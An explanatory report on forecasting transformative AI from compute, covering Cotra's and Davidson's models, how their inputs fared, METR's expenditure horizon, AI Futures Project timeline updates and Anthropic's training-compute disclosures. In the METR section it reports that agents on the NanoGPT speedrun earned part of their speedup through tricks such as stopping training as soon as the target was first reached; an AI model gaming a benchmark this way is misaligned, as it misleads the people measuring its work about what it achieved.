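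The compute forecast for *AI 2027* projects that the leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. If human speed is 13 tokens a second, the copies would together produce 650 million tokens a second, a hundred times the output of the example cluster. This would take about 4 million H100s on the uncorrected count and about 150 million with every correction in the table. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. One company could therefore meet the forecast if its agents read little and reason briefly, but not if they work like the agents of 2026 on similar chips.

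### Token prices and hourly costs in 2026

In 2026, token prices have fallen while chip rents have risen. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the fall thus reflects lower profit margins, and a forecaster who treated it all as a fall in running costs would overestimate how much those costs had dropped.

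Customers can also switch to smaller models. Ornn found that, at several levels of ability, the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the price of a comparable closed one. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were also slowing their spending fastest.

List prices give a rough estimate of what an AI agent costs per hour. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. An agent that writes 10 tokens a second and reads 25 for each one it writes would cost $5.40 an hour, with $0.90 for writing and $4.50 for reading. In an Anthropic experiment where Claude agents did alignment research, each agent cost about $22 an hour. Those agents probably used several times more tokens than the hypothetical agent, and running experiments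 may have added to the cost.

An agent at $22 an hour is much cheaper than a researcher at $150, but the comparison is fair only if both get the same amount done in an hour.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that avoids this problem. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a task is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

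The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, took about 140 hours of work. An AI judge estimated the effort behind the other records. Combined, these estimates suggest about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six AI agents the record-holding program from March 2026, access to 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each over five days. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvement that remained when the researchers repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. The expenditure horizons of these two newer models were $3,300 and $2,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest since 2024.

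The numbers depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost moves the horizon by a factor of 60 to 120. The middle row may understate the human cost, because the interviews left out most of the time that contributors spent reading, talking and thinking. One contributor estimated this background work at about 500 hours over a year. However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the agents' speedup. Some of the remaining speedup came from tricks such as ending the training run as soon as the model first reached the target.

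Experiments took 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and tokens were a minor part. A budget of $10,000 over five days comes to about $83 an hour, which leaves $8 to $25 an hour for running the model. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but expects that a more efficient set-up would not change the horizons dramatically.

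Even if one agent beats one person on a budget of $1,000, ten agents may also not beat ten people on $10,000, because copies of one model tend to find the same easy improvements and then get stuck at the same point. The 630,000 copies on a training cluster would then be worth far less than 630,000 different researchers, however cheap each hour of a copy's work was. The effect should be weaker for jobs such as answering customers, where every case is new and one copy's work doesn't leave less for the others to do.

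The study measured agents working alone, so it does not show how much they help people who direct them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that it also omitted Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since. A horizon exists only while agents' gains tail off faster than people's. If a future model keeps finding improvements at a lower cost than people at every budget, it will have no horizon. METR notes that, by many definitions, AI research would be automated once that held across the whole range of frontier work.

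## From compute requirements to dates, and how the forecasts have fared

Forecasters turn a training requirement into a date by asking when somebody will be able to pay for it. For each year they multiply three quantities:

affordable effective compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecast date is the first year in which the product reaches the requirement. Cotra estimates the requirement as a wide range, so her model instead gives a probability for each year equal to the share of the range that is affordable by then.

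### Cotra's projections

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the assumptions behind Cotra's dates, using the price from a 2022 update:

- *Price.* A dollar buys 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, and the amount doubles every 2.5 years. Cotra called her price forecasts the least robust numbers in her report, especially after 2040.
- *Spending.* The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until 2040, then grows more slowly until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest economy.
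- *Efficiency.* Better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

With a halving time of 2.5 years for efficiency, these assumptions give:

| Year | Cost of largest run | Physical compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain since 2020 | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10^27 | 4 times | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 8.6 × 10^28 | 16 times | 1.4 × 10^30 |
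| 2035 | $32 billion | 1.9 × 10^30 | 64 times | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 4.4 × 10^31 | 256 times | 1.1 × 10^34 |

The middle of Cotra's range, about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, becomes affordable around 2041. Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year in this table, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds.

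Cotra's original 2020 model gave later dates. It put the chance that the necessary compute would be affordable at about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten puts the model's median at 2053, while Cotra gave 2050 as her own median.

One reason for the later dates is that the 2020 version assumed more expensive compute. In 2022 Cotra noted that newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, that big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and that utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Together these changes mean that a dollar buys 6 to 13 times as much compute, which would make the dates two or three years earlier at the table's growth rate. Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, so most of the shift must have come from other changes in her view.

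### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improve at a fixed pace until a transformative system appears. But an AI that can do part of a researcher's job should speed up research before any AI can do all of it. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that includes this effect.

Davidson kept a training requirement for full automation and added the *effective FLOP gap*, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do a fifth of them. Between those two points in the model, AI takes over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. Effective compute then grows faster, and the next generation of AI takes over more of the work.

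The larger the gap, the longer the world spends partly automated. Suppose the gap is ten-thousandfold, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows nearly elevenfold a year and crosses the gap in 3.9 years. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress throughout, the crossing takes about 2.6 years. A tenfold gap would take less than a year to cross even without this speedup, leaving companies little time to adapt to partial automation before full automation arrived.

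Adding the loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Many forecasters in 2026 still think 2043 is late. The inputs that Davidson's model shares with Cotra's explain more of their disagreement with the model than the loop does, because AI has only recently begun to speed up research.

### Checking prices and spending

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a second set of forecasts to compare with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About 31 superforecasters answered each question that Hadshar matched to Cotra's inputs.

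| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 on average | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090. Their most aggressive forecasts give about 2065, and their most conservative give a date after 2100. Spending growth accounts for more of the gap between 2050 and 2090 than any other input.

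The superforecasters' spending forecast was wrong within months. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that a developer had spent more than $35 million on one run. The superforecasters' price and spending figures imply a largest run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, but Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B that year. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what companies would be willing to pay for a transformative system.

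Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was probably too high. The most expensive run known in 2023 cost less than a tenth of that, and Cotra herself became more doubtful of the forecast in 2022. Her price and spending figures together imply a run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, about three times an outside estimate for the largest models of 2026.

Whether the price forecasts were right depends on which price is used. Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar had passed both Cotra's forecast and the tournament's by 2023. But at late-2026 rental prices, a dollar buys 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP, a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025. The tournament's forecast was for the retail price of a new chip, and Cotra assumed the discounts that large buyers get. Neither price includes the profit of a company that rents chips out.

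The tournament also shows how little the superforecasters trusted the model. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they put the chance at 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as a year of more than 15% economic growth. They also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

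### The error in algorithmic progress

The largest error in Cotra's inputs was in algorithmic efficiency. John Crox graded Davidson's model in 2025 against data from Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten used the results in 2026 to judge Cotra's model too. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, while the forecasts had assumed about 1.3-fold for algorithms.

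The forecast growth in physical compute was about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). Over six years, the extra growth in physical compute makes effective compute about five times larger than forecast, while the extra algorithmic progress makes it about 150 times larger. Physical compute grew faster than forecast partly because developers ran their chips for longer on each model, which the forecasts had left out.

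Cotra's main source for efficiency was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute newer programs needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task nobody has achieved. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed a faster one, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, whereas the hardest tasks leave much more room for improvement.

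Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for giving efficiency and prices fixed values instead of ranges. Ranges could have shown that efficiency was one of the most important inputs, and would have put more weight on early dates.

In a simple extrapolation, the forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. The middle of Cotra's range is eleven orders of magnitude above the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in 20 years, around 2040, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would get there in eleven years, in 2031. Crox reran Davidson's full model with the newer numbers and got 2030.

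Astral Codex Ten takes this as a partial vindication because the corrected model agrees with what people in the field now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts, so the agreement is weak support. The threefold rate is also disputed. Gundlach and colleagues trace much of it to the switch to Transformers, which developers had already made by 2020. The calculation also assumes that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. The largest run in 2031 would then use 4 × 10^29 FLOP and cost about $1 trillion at late-2026 rental prices. Chips would have to get much cheaper, or algorithms improve much faster, for the date to hold.

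### Fitting the requirement to measured abilities

The AI Futures Project doesn't take its requirement from the brain. The model it released in December 2025 also uses effective compute as its scale, but it infers the amount needed from trends in what AI can already do. It forecasts a sequence of milestones:

- *Automated Coder*: a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
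- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first version used METR's time horizon. Nobody knows how long a horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend bends upwards. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds two measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

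Uplift gets the most weight, and a simplified version of the method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, estimated that engineers at leading companies were twice as fast with AI, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028.

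The result depends on survey answers and guesses. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound for current uplift. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time gives a date of spring 2030. Anthropic's employee surveys, after a correction, imply a doubling time of three and a half months, which gives late 2027 from Kokotajlo's starting point.

Revenue is a cruder check. It has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the model extrapolates this trend to produce a guess at what a company with an Automated Coder would earn. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers.

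Fitting the requirement this way removes a weakness of the anchors. If the model overstates the effective compute of every past system tenfold, it also overstates the requirement tenfold, and the forecast date stays the same. The forecast depends only on the relation between effective compute and abilities continuing. But effective compute is no longer an independent measurement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that "equal performance" has no meaning until someone chooses a test, and calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

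### The dates the newer model gives

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. Another author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

METR's study of Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts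 assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
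| Extending Anthropic's own measure of automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from running the model many times with different settings and discarding every run that didn't show the observed speed-up. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs are few and unusual. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They offer several guesses about why the model was wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

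The five methods are also not fully independent. They draw mostly on Anthropic's data, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasts. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and 80% of it were still attributed to AI, the AI-driven factor would be about 1.2, no higher than the figure assumed for May.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The November update, by contrast, puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because the first figure averages many measures, such as benchmark scores and revenue, while the second covers only how much AI helps one company's research. The second also depends on the more uncertain measurement.

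Critics point out that AI's performance on tests can differ from its performance on jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of the real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend predicts. Naam's data include little from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so Naam and the AI Futures Project are partly describing different companies. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds the shift towards earlier dates reasonable but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

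### How much compute Claude took

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is relevant to estimates of the compute requirement itself. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. According to ITHome, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic uses, and that some of the models took far less than 10^26 FLOP.

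Outside estimates had been higher. One, in the LessWrong thread *My picture of the present in AI*, starts from the power a leading company could devote to one run. It assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation and uses their speed on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The thread gives about 10^27 as a reasonable figure for Claude Mythos and for OpenAI's Spud. In the thread that backslashN started, Nesov guesses a lower figure of about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. That guess counts 16-bit operations.

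Nesov revised an estimate of the training compute for the Opus 4 models from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 7 × 10^25. Both versions use 6ND, but the old one assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, while the new one assumes 450 billion and 60. To keep the new version consistent with Anthropic's prices, Nesov had to assume that Anthropic's chips run at around 40% of capacity when serving users, instead of 60–70%. The public evidence doesn't show which version is right, so an outsider's estimate can fit that evidence and still be wrong by a factor of four.

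Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute can miss capable models for the same reason. ITHome reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, after backing 10^26 as a starting point in California's SB 53.

### Whether the requirement was too high

To compare a run of 10^26 FLOP with Cotra's figures, a forecaster has to allow for better algorithms since 2020. The table converts several requirements into the physical compute they would take in 2026, at the two central estimates of algorithmic progress:

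| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | In 2026, if efficiency tripled every year | In 2026, if efficiency grew sixfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 (lifetime anchor) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^31 (short-horizon anchor) | 1.4 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^34 (medium-horizon anchor) | 4 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^29 |

On one reading, better algorithms account for the gap and the requirement may still be right. No Claude model has sped up world economic growth tenfold, and a system that falls short of that target can show only that the target needs more compute than developers have already used, not that it needs less than forecasters thought. Cotra used this argument in 2020 to rule out the smallest requirements. Applied to a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026, it rules out requirements below roughly 7 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^30 with 2020 algorithms, which includes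 the middle of the lifetime anchor. The disclosure doesn't settle whether a requirement of 10^30 is too low, because the two rates of progress put its 2026 equivalent on opposite sides of 10^26.

The other reading is that the requirement was too high. Models trained with this little compute already do much of the work of AI research, and the anchors gave no reason to expect that so early. Cotra's larger figures come mostly from assuming that a model might need training samples lasting days or years. *Astral Codex Ten* argues that the shortest-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because models already handle tasks much longer than a few seconds without being transformative. But the anchor concerns the length of the samples a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If models that learned mainly from next-word prediction can work for hours, skills have carried over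 from short tasks to long ones, as Cotra thought they might, and that favours the smaller anchors. Reinforcement learning on long tasks weakens this inference, since it supplies some of the long samples she had in mind.

The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody measures the efficiency gain separately. Forecasters usually infer it from newer models doing more with the same compute. Any success with a small run then counts as algorithmic progress, so an estimate of the compute required with 2020 algorithms can never be shown to be too high. Testing such an estimate directly would require training an enormous model with 2020 methods, which nobody has a reason to do.

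The forecasts for 2027 allow an indirect test of Cotra's estimate. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a run of that size produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. If efficiency had improved three- to sixfold a year since 2020, training such a system in 2020 would have required between 3 × 10^30 and 4 × 10^32 FLOP, two to four orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's range. For the 2020 requirement to have been 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the middle of that range, efficiency would have had to improve elevenfold a year for seven years, which is above the central estimates but within the widest published range of 3- to 40-fold a year.

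Part of the difference could also come from the target, since an automated researcher needs fewer skills than a system that transforms the whole economy. That would matter less if the automated researcher found the algorithms the broader system needs.
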